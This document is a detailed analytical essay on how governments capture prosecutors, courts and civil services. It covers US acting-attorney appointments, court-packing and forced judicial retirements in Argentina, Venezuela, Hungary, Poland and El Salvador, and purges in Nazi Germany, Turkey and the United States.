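On the first question, the petition makes a respectable argument from the text. The Act refers to the first assistant "to the office", while the previous law said "his first assistant", which pointed more clearly to the departing official's own deputy. Congress could also have limited the role to people already in post, as it did for inspectors general.

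The argument from practice is also strong. In 2001 the Justice Department's lawyers endorsed late appointments of first assistants, and the GAO agreed. The department has since found 31 cases in its own ranks, including much of its leadership at the start of Biden's presidency. Deputies often leave with their superiors, and a new administration needs someone to run each office while the Senate considers its nominees. The petition's claim that nobody has meaningfully objected in 25 years is exaggerated, though. In 2020 a judge ruled that Cuccinelli could not be acting head of the immigration agency, because he had become "first assistant" without ever having been anyone's deputy.

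Senate delay does not explain these cases well. Trump never nominated Chattah, and he named Kelesis more than a year after the vacancy began, on the day before the appeal hearing. When the Second Circuit ruled, he had still nominated nobody for Sarcone's post. The obstacle in Nevada was the blue slip, a custom that the Senate's Republican majority chose to keep. The complaint about delay is fair in general, since the Senate confirmed no US attorneys in the first nine months of Trump's second term, though it has since begun approving many nominees in a single vote.

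The work also did not depend on Chattah, because Fahami, an experienced prosecutor, was already running the Nevada office lawfully when Bondi replaced her. According to the petition, the attorney general wanted "leadership aligned with the President's priorities". An elected president can reasonably want that, but the Senate is supposed to examine it.

Eight of the nine appeals judges who have ruled on the first question rejected the government's view. Their rulings probably still leave some way to avoid confirmation. O'Connell, in Stanford Law School's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump’s Strategy of Picking U.S. Attorneys* (2026), thought the Ninth Circuit might accept dividing a US attorney's powers among several people. The Justice Department had already split the job among three officials in New Jersey after Habba left, but a district judge ruled against the arrangement.

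The Supreme Court's docket for *United States v. Devonte Devon Jackson, et al* (2026) shows that the justices were due to discuss the petition in private on 4 December 2026 and had not ruled on it before then. The Court hears a case only if at least four of the nine justices vote to do so. If it declines, the Ninth Circuit's ruling will stand and Chattah will lose her authority over the Nevada prosecutions.

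## Adding seats and taking over the selection of judges

A judge can dismiss a loyal prosecutor's cases, as a federal judge did with Lindsey Halligan's indictments of James Comey and Letitia James. A ruler can reduce that risk by changing who sits on the courts, especially the highest ones, which make the final rulings on elections, decrees and the powers of every other gatekeeper.

### Expanding, emptying and swapping

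Kosař and Šipulová collected cases of court-packing from around the world and sorted them into three strategies.

| Strategy | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | Adding seats | Argentina in 1990, Venezuela in 2004 |
| Emptying | Cutting seats, blocking the selection of new judges, forcing judges to take leave, keeping them off cases | A Czech president who left seats on the Constitutional Court unfilled |
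| Swapping | Lowering the retirement age, shortening terms, vetting, abusive disciplinary or criminal cases, impeachment, dismissal, forced resignation, offers of better jobs, appointing successors early, violence | El Salvador's assembly, which removed all five constitutional judges on its first day in May 2021 |

Adding seats is the most common method, probably because it looks the most lawful. No judge loses a job, and the government can say that the court has too much work. Shrinking the court is harder to defend, because a smaller court takes longer to decide its cases. When legislatures have cut seats, they have almost always been undoing an earlier enlargement. Governments that replaced sitting judges have cited corruption, the judges' service under a former dictatorship and the need to make room for younger lawyers.

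### How many judges a majority takes

The number of judges a ruler must add, remove or replace to win a majority depends on the gap between opponents and supporters on the court. A ruler who adds seats needs one more than the gap. Removing opponents and leaving their seats empty takes the same number. Replacing opponents takes about half as many changes, because each one takes away an opposing vote and adds a supporting one.

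| Court | Supporters–opponents | New seats needed | Removals needed | Replacements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1937 | 3–6 | 4 (7–6) | 4 (3–2) | 2 (5–4) |
| Argentina, before the 1990 packing | 0–5 | 6 (6–5) | Not possible | 3 (3–2) |
| Venezuela, early 2004 | 10–10 | 1 (11–10) | 1 (10–9) | 1 (11–9) |

The table assumes the worst case for the first two presidents, in which both American swing justices opposed Franklin Roosevelt and Carlos Menem could count on none of Argentina's five judges.

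Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990. His four appointees could have been outvoted by the five sitting judges, but two of the five resigned, including Jorge Bacqué, who left over the enlargement. Menem replaced both and so chose six of the nine judges, a result Argentines called the "automatic majority".

The new court upheld a drastic economic programme that Menem had imposed by decree, although Daly notes that the constitution gave the president no such power. The court also let him remove an attorney general who was investigating corruption. In a case against the central bank, it replaced a completed judgment in its official register with one that suited the government better.

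In Venezuela, lawyers generally believed that the 20 judges of the Supreme Court were evenly split between allies and opponents of President Hugo Chávez. A law of May 2004 added 12 seats, although one would have been enough to give him a majority. The court's six chambers help to explain the number. Most had three judges, so two new allies could turn a 2–1 defeat into a 3–2 victory. A US embassy cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 04CARACAS3846* (2004), reports that every chamber gained two judges.

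The same law let the National Assembly annul a judge's appointment by a simple majority, although the constitution required a two-thirds majority to remove a judge. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* describes how the assembly used this power against Franklin Arrieche, who had written a ruling in favour of four generals accused of joining a coup in 2002. The assembly had tried to remove him that year, but the court blocked it. This time the court's constitutional chamber, which Chávez's allies controlled, let the removal stand. Two other judges, who had ruled for the opposition over a referendum to recall Chávez, retired when they faced indefinite suspension.

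In December the assembly filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies in one day. According to Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela* (2004), the governing coalition did not tell opposition members who the nominees were until the vote. Pedro Carreño, a pro-government legislator, promised that "this time we will not score own goals". If all 17 were loyal, Chávez now had the support of 25 to 27 of the 32 judges.

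Some supporters of the law said the judges were overworked, but judges told Human Rights Watch that only two of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. The packed court then removed about 400 lower-court judges, most of whom held provisional posts and so had no tenure protection. The court took three years to deal with challenges to the 2004 law and dismissed them without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Three judges who owed their seats to the law took part, including one who had sponsored it in the assembly.

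A ruler can also benefit from packing a court without winning a majority on it. In an example from Kosař and Šipulová, a government with five of a court's 13 judges adds and fills two seats, which gives it seven of 15. If the enlarged court needs nine votes to strike down a law, the other eight judges can no longer do it on their own.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. Until then, a committee with one member from each parliamentary party had nominated constitutional judges, so the government needed some opposition support. In July 2010 Fidesz made the committee's membership proportional to each party's seats. It could then nominate and elect judges without any other party's support.

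Hungary's Constitutional Court still had a majority of earlier appointees in October 2010, when it struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance payments to public employees. Parliament responded within weeks by taking away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of them. From 2012, ordinary citizens could no longer ask the court to review a law that did not affect them personally.

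In March 2013 parliament annulled all the court's rulings from before the new constitution of 2012, and wrote into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down. Fidesz had captured the court by changing its judges, but it also bypassed the court instead of waiting for them to act. It could do this because it held two-thirds of parliament, enough to overrule the court by constitutional amendment.

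The ordinary courts took longer to capture. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, criticised the government's plans for the judiciary. Parliament cut his term short at the start of 2012, when the court became the Kúria. It also required the Kúria's president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary, so Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

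The government later wanted the post for András Zs. Varga, a constitutional judge and former deputy prosecutor general who had never sat in an ordinary court. Parliament changed the law so that years on the Constitutional Court counted as judicial experience and constitutional judges could move to the ordinary courts without competing for a post. The National Judicial Council, whose members are mostly judges elected by their peers, voted 13 to one against Varga, but its opinion was not binding. Parliament elected him to a nine-year term in October 2020.

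*Hungary's 14th Constitutional Amendment* (Farkas, 2025) describes slower changes lower down the court system. Since 2017, the points system for ranking applicants for judgeships has favoured people from government departments over those already working in the courts. An official who becomes an administrative judge need not step aside when a former employer is a party to the case. Farkas, who works for a human rights group critical of Orbán's government, still considered the courts only partly captured in 2025. Nearly a thousand judges had signed statements against tying a pay rise to vaguely described reforms.

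### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Law and Justice, the party that governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, never had enough seats to amend the constitution. It relied instead on ordinary laws and a friendly president, and sometimes it ignored the courts.

The Sejm, Poland's lower house, elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for nine-year terms. Five terms were due to end in November and December 2015, around the time of a parliamentary election that the governing party, Civic Platform, expected to lose. In June the party passed an act with a special nomination deadline for that year, and on 8 October the outgoing Sejm elected all five successors. Three of the seats would fall vacant before the new Sejm met, and two afterwards.

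President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. After winning the election, Law and Justice declared the judges' selection void and on 2 December chose five of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the tribunal was due to rule. The tribunal held on 3 December that the old Sejm could fill the first three seats but not the other two, and that the president had to swear in the three judges it had properly elected. Duda never did, so Law and Justice kept all five seats although it was entitled to fill only two.

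The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let the three extra judges hear cases, which left 12 judges. In late December parliament passed a law requiring at least 13 judges to hear most important cases, so the tribunal could not decide them without at least one of the three. The law also required a two-thirds majority to strike down legislation. The 12 judges met anyway in March 2016 and ruled the law unconstitutional.

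A tribunal ruling takes effect only when the government publishes it in the official journal. The government had already delayed publishing the ruling of 3 December, and now it refused to publish the March one, arguing that judges who ignored the new rules had not issued a valid judgment. Governments had treated publication as a clerical duty, but this one now used it to block the court's rulings.

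Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016. Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected in December 2015, and she let the three disputed judges hear cases. When another judge resigned in January 2017, Law and Justice chose the successor. This gave it eight of the 15 seats, a bare majority that depended on the three disputed seats. Przyłębska then sent the tribunal's vice-president on leave for the last months of his term. Three other judges could no longer sit in many cases after the justice minister questioned their 2010 election, which nobody had challenged for years.

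The European Court of Human Rights examined the disputed seats in a case brought by Xero Flor, a Polish company that grows turf. The company wanted full compensation for damage wild animals had done to its turf, and it challenged a rule that limited the amount. In 2017 a panel of five Polish constitutional judges, one of whom held a disputed seat, ended that challenge by three votes to two without deciding it.

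In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the judge's election had clearly broken Polish law, whether the rule it broke was fundamental to appointing judges, and whether Polish courts had remedied the breach. It found a serious, unremedied breach, so the panel was not a "tribunal established by law". Xero Flor did not have to prove that the judge was biased. This makes the test useful against court packing, because there is rarely evidence that a captured court was given instructions. Poland's tribunal responded that the European guarantee of a fair trial did not apply to its proceedings.

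The EU's Court of Justice also found, in December 2025, that the three appointments had broken fundamental rules. Kida and Marcin Romanowski, who was a deputy justice minister under Law and Justice, defend the appointments in *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*. They argue that the October elections lapsed with the old Sejm because the judges had not taken the oath, so the new Sejm could start again. They also point out that the tribunal can review laws but not individual elections. They have a good case against Civic Platform, which they accuse of trying to secure all 15 seats. But the oaths were missing only because Duda refused to hear them. If that were enough to cancel an election, any president could veto the Sejm's choice of judges by refusing to hear their oaths.

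### Poland's judicial council and disciplinary system

The tribunal reviews laws, but thousands of ordinary judges decide individual cases. The National Council of the Judiciary chooses the candidates for these judgeships, and the president appoints them. Judges used to elect 15 of the council's 25 members from among themselves. A law of December 2017 ended those members' terms early and let the Sejm choose the judges who would replace them. Politicians already chose or supplied eight other members, so they now controlled the selection of 23.

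Poland's Law and Justice party argued that judges had been running a closed profession, and that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its judicial council. But Spain requires a three-fifths majority, while Poland's law required one only in the first vote, after which a simple majority was enough.

Taking over the selection of judges is slower than adding seats, because judges have to leave before anyone can replace them. Law and Justice sped this up at the Supreme Court by raising the number of judges from 81 to 120 and lowering their retirement age. The new council filled two new chambers there, one that could rule on the validity of elections and another that handled disciplinary cases against judges.

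The Disciplinary Chamber could suspend judges, cut their pay and lift their immunity from prosecution. Officials chosen by the justice minister brought cases against judges for reasons that had little to do with misconduct. Kosař and Šipulová report that Dorota Lutostańska faced proceedings for wearing a T-shirt with the word "Constitution". Alina Czubieniak faced them after ruling that a mentally disabled defendant had not had a fair trial. Other judges faced proceedings for asking the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

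From February 2020, judges could also be punished for questioning whether another judge's appointment was valid. The rule protected the new appointments by making it risky for judges to apply the tests European courts were developing.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the disciplinary system in July 2021 and later fined Poland a million euros a day for not suspending it. Poland's parliament abolished the disciplinary chamber in 2022 but moved its work to another chamber. The judicial council stayed as it was, and by the time Law and Justice lost power in 2023, more than 2,000 judges had been appointed or promoted through it.

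### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

A large majority in the legislature does not guarantee that packing will succeed. Franklin Roosevelt won the 1936 election by a landslide, and his Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate. In February 1937, after the Supreme Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, he proposed adding one justice, up to a maximum of six, for each sitting justice who had served at least ten years and stayed on past 70. Six justices qualified, so the plan would have given him six new seats at once, though he needed only four even on the table's pessimistic count.

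Roosevelt first said that elderly justices could not keep up with their work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered with a letter showing that the Court was up to date. Roosevelt had by then begun to argue openly that the Court was blocking his programme, but his original argument had damaged trust in him.

The need for the plan also faded. In March the Court upheld a state minimum wage five to four, and in April it upheld a major labour law. Many people thought Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides to save the Court, though he had voted in the minimum-wage case before Roosevelt announced the plan. In May one of the most conservative justices announced his retirement, which gave Roosevelt a seat to fill in the ordinary way.

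In June the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had a Democratic majority, rejected the bill. In its report, quoted by the human rights lawyer Joanne Mariner, the committee called the plan "a needless, futile and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". Joseph Robinson, the Senate leader who had been holding the votes together, died in July. A week later the Senate killed the bill by voting 70 to 20 to send it back to committee.

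Roosevelt's plan to add seats failed because members of his own party opposed it. Senators had their own voters and donors, and many could stay in office without the president's support. By the end of 1941 he had nominated seven of the nine justices anyway, as sitting justices died or retired. Kosař and Šipulová do not count this as packing, because he used the normal procedure to fill vacancies he had not created.

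### When packing might be justified

Argentina also offers the best case for changing a court's membership. When its military dictatorship ended in 1983, the Supreme Court's judges resigned after President Raúl Alfonsín's plan to remove them became public. He appointed respected jurists with support from both main parties. The new judges sometimes ruled against him, for example when his government tried to reduce pensions without Congress's approval during an economic crisis.

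Daly thinks the purge was justified but badly done. Alfonsín could have impeached the judges in public to show why this case was exceptional. He relied on informal pressure instead, which left in place the old custom of presidents choosing their own courts, and Menem used it six years later. Daly accepts that Menem might have packed the court anyway.

Daly draws on this history and Turkey's to identify five things to examine: the state of the country's democracy, the stated purpose, the alternatives, the openness of the process and the risk of repetition. Braver suggests in *Court-Packing and Democratic Context* that the first may matter most. Packing is very unlikely to be legitimate in a dictatorship, where it serves the ruler, or in a secure democracy, which doesn't need it, so the hard cases are the countries in between.

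Kosař and Šipulová's rule requires a response to earlier packing to be proportionate, which can be hard to judge. Some American scholars say that Senate Republicans packed the Supreme Court by refusing to vote on Barack Obama's nominee in 2016 and then confirming Amy Coney Barrett just before the 2020 election. If both were packing, the rule would allow Democrats to add two seats, but the two parties would have to agree on what counted as packing, and they don't. One model of repeated partisan packing predicts a court of 23 justices within 50 years. The rule also gives little protection once a government has packed an entire court, because a proportionate response could then replace every judge.

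Dixon, in *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, doubts that any such criteria can prevent abuse. A would-be autocrat can hold consultations and speak of restoring democracy as easily as anyone else. Dixon calls a promise to make the change only once "cheap talk", because it does not bind the next government.

Turkey's experience supports some of this doubt. In a 2010 referendum, 58 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 full members to 17 and let individuals bring cases to it. A referendum is one of the safeguards that Kosař and Šipulová accept. For a few years the larger court was fairly independent. By July 2014 it had found violations of individual rights in 165 judgments and overturned government bans on Twitter and YouTube. But after a failed coup in 2016, it dismissed two of its own members over alleged links to the plotters,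 and the president's power over the judiciary grew.

The criteria are still useful for rejecting bad plans. Venezuela's enlargement had a weak stated reason, no opposition support and a secret list of nominees, and observers could see all of this before the new judges had decided any cases. A government that really needs more judges can more safely add them slowly, so that later governments choose many of them. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew this way, from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, under several presidents and justice ministers and with the consent of its chief justice.

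## Forcing judges into early retirement

A parliament can remove sitting judges by lowering the retirement age, which retires every judge over the new age on a pension. If it adds seats to the court instead, the old judges stay and can still write dissents and run the court's administration.

Nearly every public employee has a retirement age, so lowering it for judges can pass for routine pension policy. To dismiss a judge for misconduct, the government needs evidence and a hearing, which the judge might win. A retirement law lets it remove judges by age, without accusing anyone. Older judges tend to hold the top posts, so the law removes many of the people who assign cases and supervise younger colleagues. It also opens vacancies in a single year that would otherwise have appeared over several.

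Lowering the retirement age can work against a ruler because it removes friendly judges along with hostile ones. Poland and El Salvador dealt with this by allowing discretionary exceptions. Governments seeking to restore the rule of law use age limits too, as Hungary's new majority did for constitutional judges in 2026.

### Hungary's cut from 70 to 62

Since 1869, Hungarian judges had been able to serve until age 70. In April 2011, shortly before the final vote on a new constitution, Fidesz added a rule that judges must leave at the general retirement age, then 62. It did so without consultation or any study of the effects, according to Halmai (2017) in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*. Court presidents, including András Baka of the Supreme Court, wrote to the country's leaders to warn that 274 judges, a tenth of the total, would have to end their careers in 2012. The European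 Court of Human Rights described this letter in its first judgment on Baka's own case.

The law hit the top of the judiciary hardest. According to Halmai, it removed four of the five appeal court presidents, six of the 20 county court presidents and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges. Parliament had also frozen judicial appointments from June 2011 until the end of the year, so Baka could not choose new court leaders before the rules changed. From 2012 the head of a new National Judicial Office could pick any of the top three candidates for a judgeship, or reject them all. Parliament gave that job to Tünde Handó, whose husband was a leading Fidesz politician.

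Judges who had turned 62 before 2012 had to leave on 30 June 2012, and those who turned 62 during 2012 had to leave on 31 December. On 16 July the Constitutional Court ruled in the judges' favour. It held that such a sudden change interfered with judicial independence. It also found that Hungary had no single "general" retirement age, because the pension age depended on a person's year of birth. Some of the judges Fidesz had chosen for the court dissented, arguing that independence protects a judge's decisions in particular cases but not the judge's job. That distinction is hard to accept, since a judge who can easily lose the job has a reason to worry about the decisions.

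The ruling annulled the law retroactively but did not reinstate any judges. The first group had already left, and Hungary's president had signed the second group's release ten days before the ruling. He said he had no power to withdraw his decisions. The National Judicial Office told the judges to go to the labour courts, and said that even those who won would not displace the people hired or promoted in their place. Orbán told reporters that the new system would stay.

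The European Commission had meanwhile sued Hungary for age discrimination. Hungary reasonably replied that judges had enjoyed a privilege, since other public employees could not stay on until 70 and some judges had drawn a salary and a pension at the same time. In *Commission v Hungary*, decided on 6 November 2012, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a uniform retirement age and a better mix of ages were legitimate aims.

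The Court ruled against the law mainly because the change was so abrupt. Hungary cut the judges' retirement age by eight years and gave them at most a year's notice after the law took effect, though their pensions would be at least 30 per cent lower than their pay. It was raising the general pension age by only three years, over eight years, and had announced this four years in advance. The Court also found that the cut would not produce a better mix of ages. Eight age groups would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013, and departures would slow further as the pension age rose to 65, so young lawyers who applied after 2012 would find far fewer openings than those who applied that year.

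On this reasoning, a gradual cut could have been lawful, but it would have given the government few vacancies. The Court did not discuss judicial independence, although its Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had raised the issue.

In March 2013 parliament replaced the law with one that lowered the retirement age to 65 over ten years. Most of the judges forced out under the old law could return with back pay, take a year's salary as compensation or go on a paid stand-by list. But a former court president or head of division could return to that post only if it was still vacant. In 2012 the government had assured the EU court that recruiting new judges would not affect any later reinstatement.

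Halmai reports that 164 judges sued and all of them won. Only 56 asked to return and did so, and others had filled most of the leadership posts they had held. The 56 were about a fifth of the 274, but this share is approximate because the European Commission (2013) used the figure of 274 for judges and prosecutors together. The Commission was satisfied and closed its case in November 2013.

Many of the judges had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2012, before parliament offered any compensation. In *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018), those who had since taken the money argued that they had given up on returning because others held their old posts. The Court rejected their complaints because it found that they had chosen freely and that the payments, of at least about €25,000, were adequate.

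The age limit has since almost returned to its original level. Amnesty International Hungary's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026) describes a 2025 law that lets any judge who asks stay on for five years after 65.

### The chief justice whose term ended early

The retirement law did not apply to Baka, who was 59, so parliament used the new constitution's transitional provisions to end his term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. The formal reason was that the court had been renamed the Kúria, though its powers had changed little. Baka had publicly criticised the lower retirement age, among other plans.

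No Hungarian court could review the decision, because the constitution had ended his term. An ordinary law removed his deputy, who could therefore complain to the Constitutional Court, but it rejected the complaint by eight votes to seven.

In *Baka v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in June 2016 that Hungary had violated Baka's right of access to a court and his freedom of expression. The court could award him compensation but could not reinstate him, and his six-year term would have ended a year before the ruling.

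The judgment also obliged Hungary to change its laws to prevent a repeat. Ten years later, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026), Hungary had not done so, and the Kúria's president could still lose the post without effective review by an independent judicial body.

Baka returned to public life in August 2026, when Hungary's new parliament elected him president of the country with 140 of a possible 199 votes. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reported in *Екс-глава Верховного суду став президентом в Угорщині* (2026) that the opposition called him a hypocrite because parliament had removed his predecessor with a constitutional amendment written for that purpose.

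### Poland's Supreme Court in 2018

Poland's Law and Justice party lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 in a law that took effect on 3 April 2018. The law applied to sitting judges, and 27 of the 72 faced early retirement. A judge who wanted to stay could ask President Duda for three more years, and later for another three. The law set no criteria for his decision and allowed no appeal. Duda could keep the judges he liked, and those hoping for an extension had a reason not to displease him.

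Małgorzata Gersdorf, the court's First President, was 65. But the Polish constitution gives the First President a six-year term, and hers ran until April 2020. Law and Justice, unlike Fidesz, lacked the votes to amend the constitution. Gersdorf argued that an ordinary law could not shorten her term, so she refused to ask Duda for an extension. On 4 July, when the government considered her retired, she went to work while supporters gathered outside.

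The European Commission sued Poland on 2 October and asked for interim measures, temporary orders that apply until a court decides the case. On 19 October the EU court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the retirement rules and let the judges work on the same terms as before. The order also barred Poland from replacing them or appointing a new First President. Gersdorf called her colleagues back to work. In November the Polish parliament passed a law that reinstated the judges and treated their service as unbroken.

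The final judgment, *Commission v Poland* (2019), came the following June. Poland defended the law much as Hungary had, saying it was meant to match the general retirement age and improve the mix of ages on the court. This time the EU court seriously doubted that these were the real aims, partly because the government's explanation of the bill suggested that the government wanted to sideline a group of judges. The EU court ruled that lowering the retirement age violated the principle that judges cannot be removed early without compelling reasons, and that Duda's unlimited discretion could make people doubt the independence of any judge who depended on it.

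The Court relied on the EU treaty's guarantee of effective judicial protection rather than on employment law. Bogdanowicz and Taborowski, in *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis*, call this the first case brought by the Commission in which the Court held that a member state had infringed judicial independence. Later in 2019 the Court also ruled against a similar law for Poland's ordinary courts. That law had set the retirement age at 60 for women and 65 for men and let the justice minister decide who could stay on.

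### El Salvador in 2021

President Nayib Bukele's party won two-thirds of the seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly in 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, whom it accused of obstructing the government's response to the pandemic. It chose their replacements the same night, and police escorted the new judges into the court building. The dismissed judges declared their removal unconstitutional, but nobody enforced the ruling.

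On 30 June the assembly appointed five more Supreme Court judges. It had now chosen ten of the 15, although the law allows each new assembly to choose only five, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador* (2021).

The retirement law followed on 31 August. It ended the careers of judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years. El Salvador had previously set no compulsory retirement age. The Rio Times' *New El Salvador law orders compulsory retirement* reported that it affected a third of the country's 690 judges. The Supreme Court could keep older judges for reasons of "necessity or specialty", so the judges the assembly had just appointed to that court could decide who stayed. The law also exempted the Supreme Court's own judges.

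The assembly's president, Ernesto Castro, defended the law by saying that the country had had enough of corrupt judges. But the law removed judges by age, so a corrupt judge of 45 would keep the job. Among those removed was Jorge Guzmán, who was investigating the army's massacre of about 1,000 civilians at El Mozote in 1981. LatinNews' *El Salvador* (2021) reported that the Supreme Court had installed 98 new judges by early October.

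On 3 September the new constitutional chamber ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid. The ruling allowed Bukele to run again, and he won in 2024. Later that year the assembly re-elected Óscar López Jerez, who had headed the judiciary since May 2021, and gave another Supreme Court seat to an undersecretary from Bukele's own office, according to El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly elects new magistrates of the Supreme Court of Justice* (2024).

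### Why winning in court was often not enough

| Case | Judges affected | Court response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2012 | About 274 | Two rulings against the law within about four months of the first departures | 56 returned, mostly without their leadership posts |
| András Baka, 2012 | The chief justice | Compensation after four and a half years | He never got the post back |
| Poland, 2018 | Up to 27 of 72 | An order to restore the judges after three and a half months | Gersdorf and her colleagues resumed work |
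| El Salvador, 2021 | Five constitutional judges and about 230 others | No independent constitutional court left to hear a challenge | The assembly's appointees kept control |

The outcomes in Poland and Hungary depended on whether a remedy took effect before successors were appointed. The EU court's speed does not explain the difference, because its judgment against Hungary came nearly as soon after the first departures as its order against Poland. The Polish order took effect while Gersdorf's post was still open and prohibited the government from filling it. The Hungarian judgment established a breach and left Hungary to decide how to repair it. Parliament took another four months, and by then other people held most of the leadership posts.

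Tenure protects the successors of judges who were forced out, as it protects the judges added to a packed court. Restoring a court president means demoting a successor who may have done nothing wrong. The old judges also gain less from returning as time passes. A Hungarian judge born in 1947 who went back in 2013 would still have had to retire at 69, probably without leading a court again, so a year's salary may have seemed the better offer.

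Compensation from a labour court is fair to the judge, but it does nothing for people who have lost the chance to have their cases heard by someone the government did not choose.

National courts can restore a judge if the post still exists, as a recent Hungarian case shows. In November 2024 the Kúria's president, András Zs. Varga, suspended András Kovács as head of a judicial panel for two years, after Kovács criticised how the court assigned cases. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee reports that two courts had found the suspension unlawful by June 2025. Varga dropped his appeal that November, and Kovács returned as an acting head of panel with about a year of the suspension left.

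Even Poland's success was temporary. While the older judges fought to keep their seats, Law and Justice was filling new ones through the judicial council it controlled. When Gersdorf's term ended in April 2020, Duda replaced her with Małgorzata Manowska, who had joined the court through that council in 2018. Another candidate, Włodzimierz Wróbel, had received twice as many votes from the court's judges.

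## Purging and replacing civil servants

A national civil service is much larger than a court. It can employ more than a million people, while Poland's Supreme Court had 72 judges when Law and Justice tried to retire the older ones. A ruler who dismissed every civil servant would have nobody to collect taxes or pay pensions, so most purges remove a small share of officials and rely on fear to influence the others.

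### The steps of a purge

A purge begins with a list of officials the ruler considers disloyal. The evidence may be party membership, a colleague's denunciation, a bank account or which president appointed them. Most career officials have tenure protection, so the government also needs a legal ground for dismissing them. It can pass a new law, use emergency powers or claim that the constitution already lets it dismiss officials at will.

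A dismissed civil servant's appeal, like a judge's, helps most if it succeeds before someone else has the job. Governments have prevented this by abolishing the appeal, sending it to a body they control or delaying it for years. Meanwhile they fill the posts with people they trust. Civil servants who keep their jobs have seen what happened to their colleagues, and may become more obedient without being told to.

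### Germany's law of 1933

On 7 April 1933, two weeks after the Enabling Act, Hitler's cabinet issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. The title referred to a common complaint that Weimar governments had given posts to party supporters. The law covered judges, teachers and professors as well as administrators, and it gave several grounds for removing them:

- Officials who had joined since November 1918 without the usual training lost their posts.
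- Officials of "non-Aryan" descent had to retire. A regulation issued four days later applied this to anyone with one Jewish parent or grandparent.
- Ministers could dismiss officials whose past politics gave no assurance that they would always support the "national state".
- Ministers could also retire people to simplify the administration, without alleging any fault.

Officials had to fill in questionnaires about their ancestry and politics, and the ministries used the answers to draw up their lists. The minister's decision was final, and the law barred the courts from reviewing it.

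Because President Hindenburg objected to dismissing Jewish veterans, the law spared Jewish officials who had fought at the front, lost a father or son in the war or held their posts since August 1914. Nearly half of the Jewish judges and prosecutors qualified, probably far more than the Nazis had expected. But the exemption depended on Hindenburg, who died in August 1934. Regulations under the Nuremberg race laws forced out the remaining Jewish officials by the end of 1935.

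Historians usually estimate that the 1933 law removed between 1 and 2 per cent of all officials. The share was much higher among senior officials, at around one in eight in Prussia. Most of the others stayed and adapted. Many of the Germans who rushed to join the Nazi Party that spring were civil servants and teachers, and the party stopped accepting most new applicants on 1 May. From August 1934 officials swore an oath of obedience to Hitler by name.

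### Turkey's lists

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and about 250 people died opposing the coup. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied involvement. Gülen's movement had placed supporters in the police, the courts and the army over many years, so the government had a real security problem. But the government purged far more people than it could connect to the plot.

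Turkey's judicial council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt. Johannes Hahn, a member of the European Commission, said the lists seemed to have been prepared beforehand. The council eventually dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, more than a quarter of the total.

The government dismissed other officials by emergency decree, with lists of names attached. One decree, on 1 September 2016, removed about 50,000 people. The government asserted that everyone on the list belonged to or had links with a terrorist organisation or another group threatening national security, but it gave no evidence about any of them. A teacher could learn she had been dismissed by finding her name in the official gazette. She would also lose her passport and could never work for the state again. By the time the emergency ended in July 2018, the government had dismissed more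 than 125,000 people by decree.

At first these people had nowhere to appeal, because the Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees. Under pressure from the Council of Europe, the government created a review commission in January 2017. Ministers chose most of its seven members, and it decided cases on paper, without hearings. It issued its first decisions that December. By January 2023 it had decided 127,292 applications, or about 100 every working day, and accepted 17,960 of them (14 per cent). People it rejected could then go to the administrative courts, many of them more than five years after losing their jobs.

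The European Court of Human Rights added to the delay. In *Köksal v. Turkey* (2017), it told a dismissed teacher to apply to the commission first, although the commission was not yet accepting applications. Its later rulings were more useful to dismissed workers. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), it found that Turkish courts had never properly examined the alleged links that led to a development agency employee's dismissal.

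In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a former teacher whom Turkey had convicted of terrorism mainly for using ByLock, a messaging app popular with Gülen's followers. The Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt. The European court had about 8,500 similar complaints pending. A Turkish court retried the teacher in 2024 and convicted him again.

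### Inspectors general and military lawyers

In the United States, Donald Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing in federal agencies, on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the firings were unlawful. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because Trump could have given notice and fired them again a month later.

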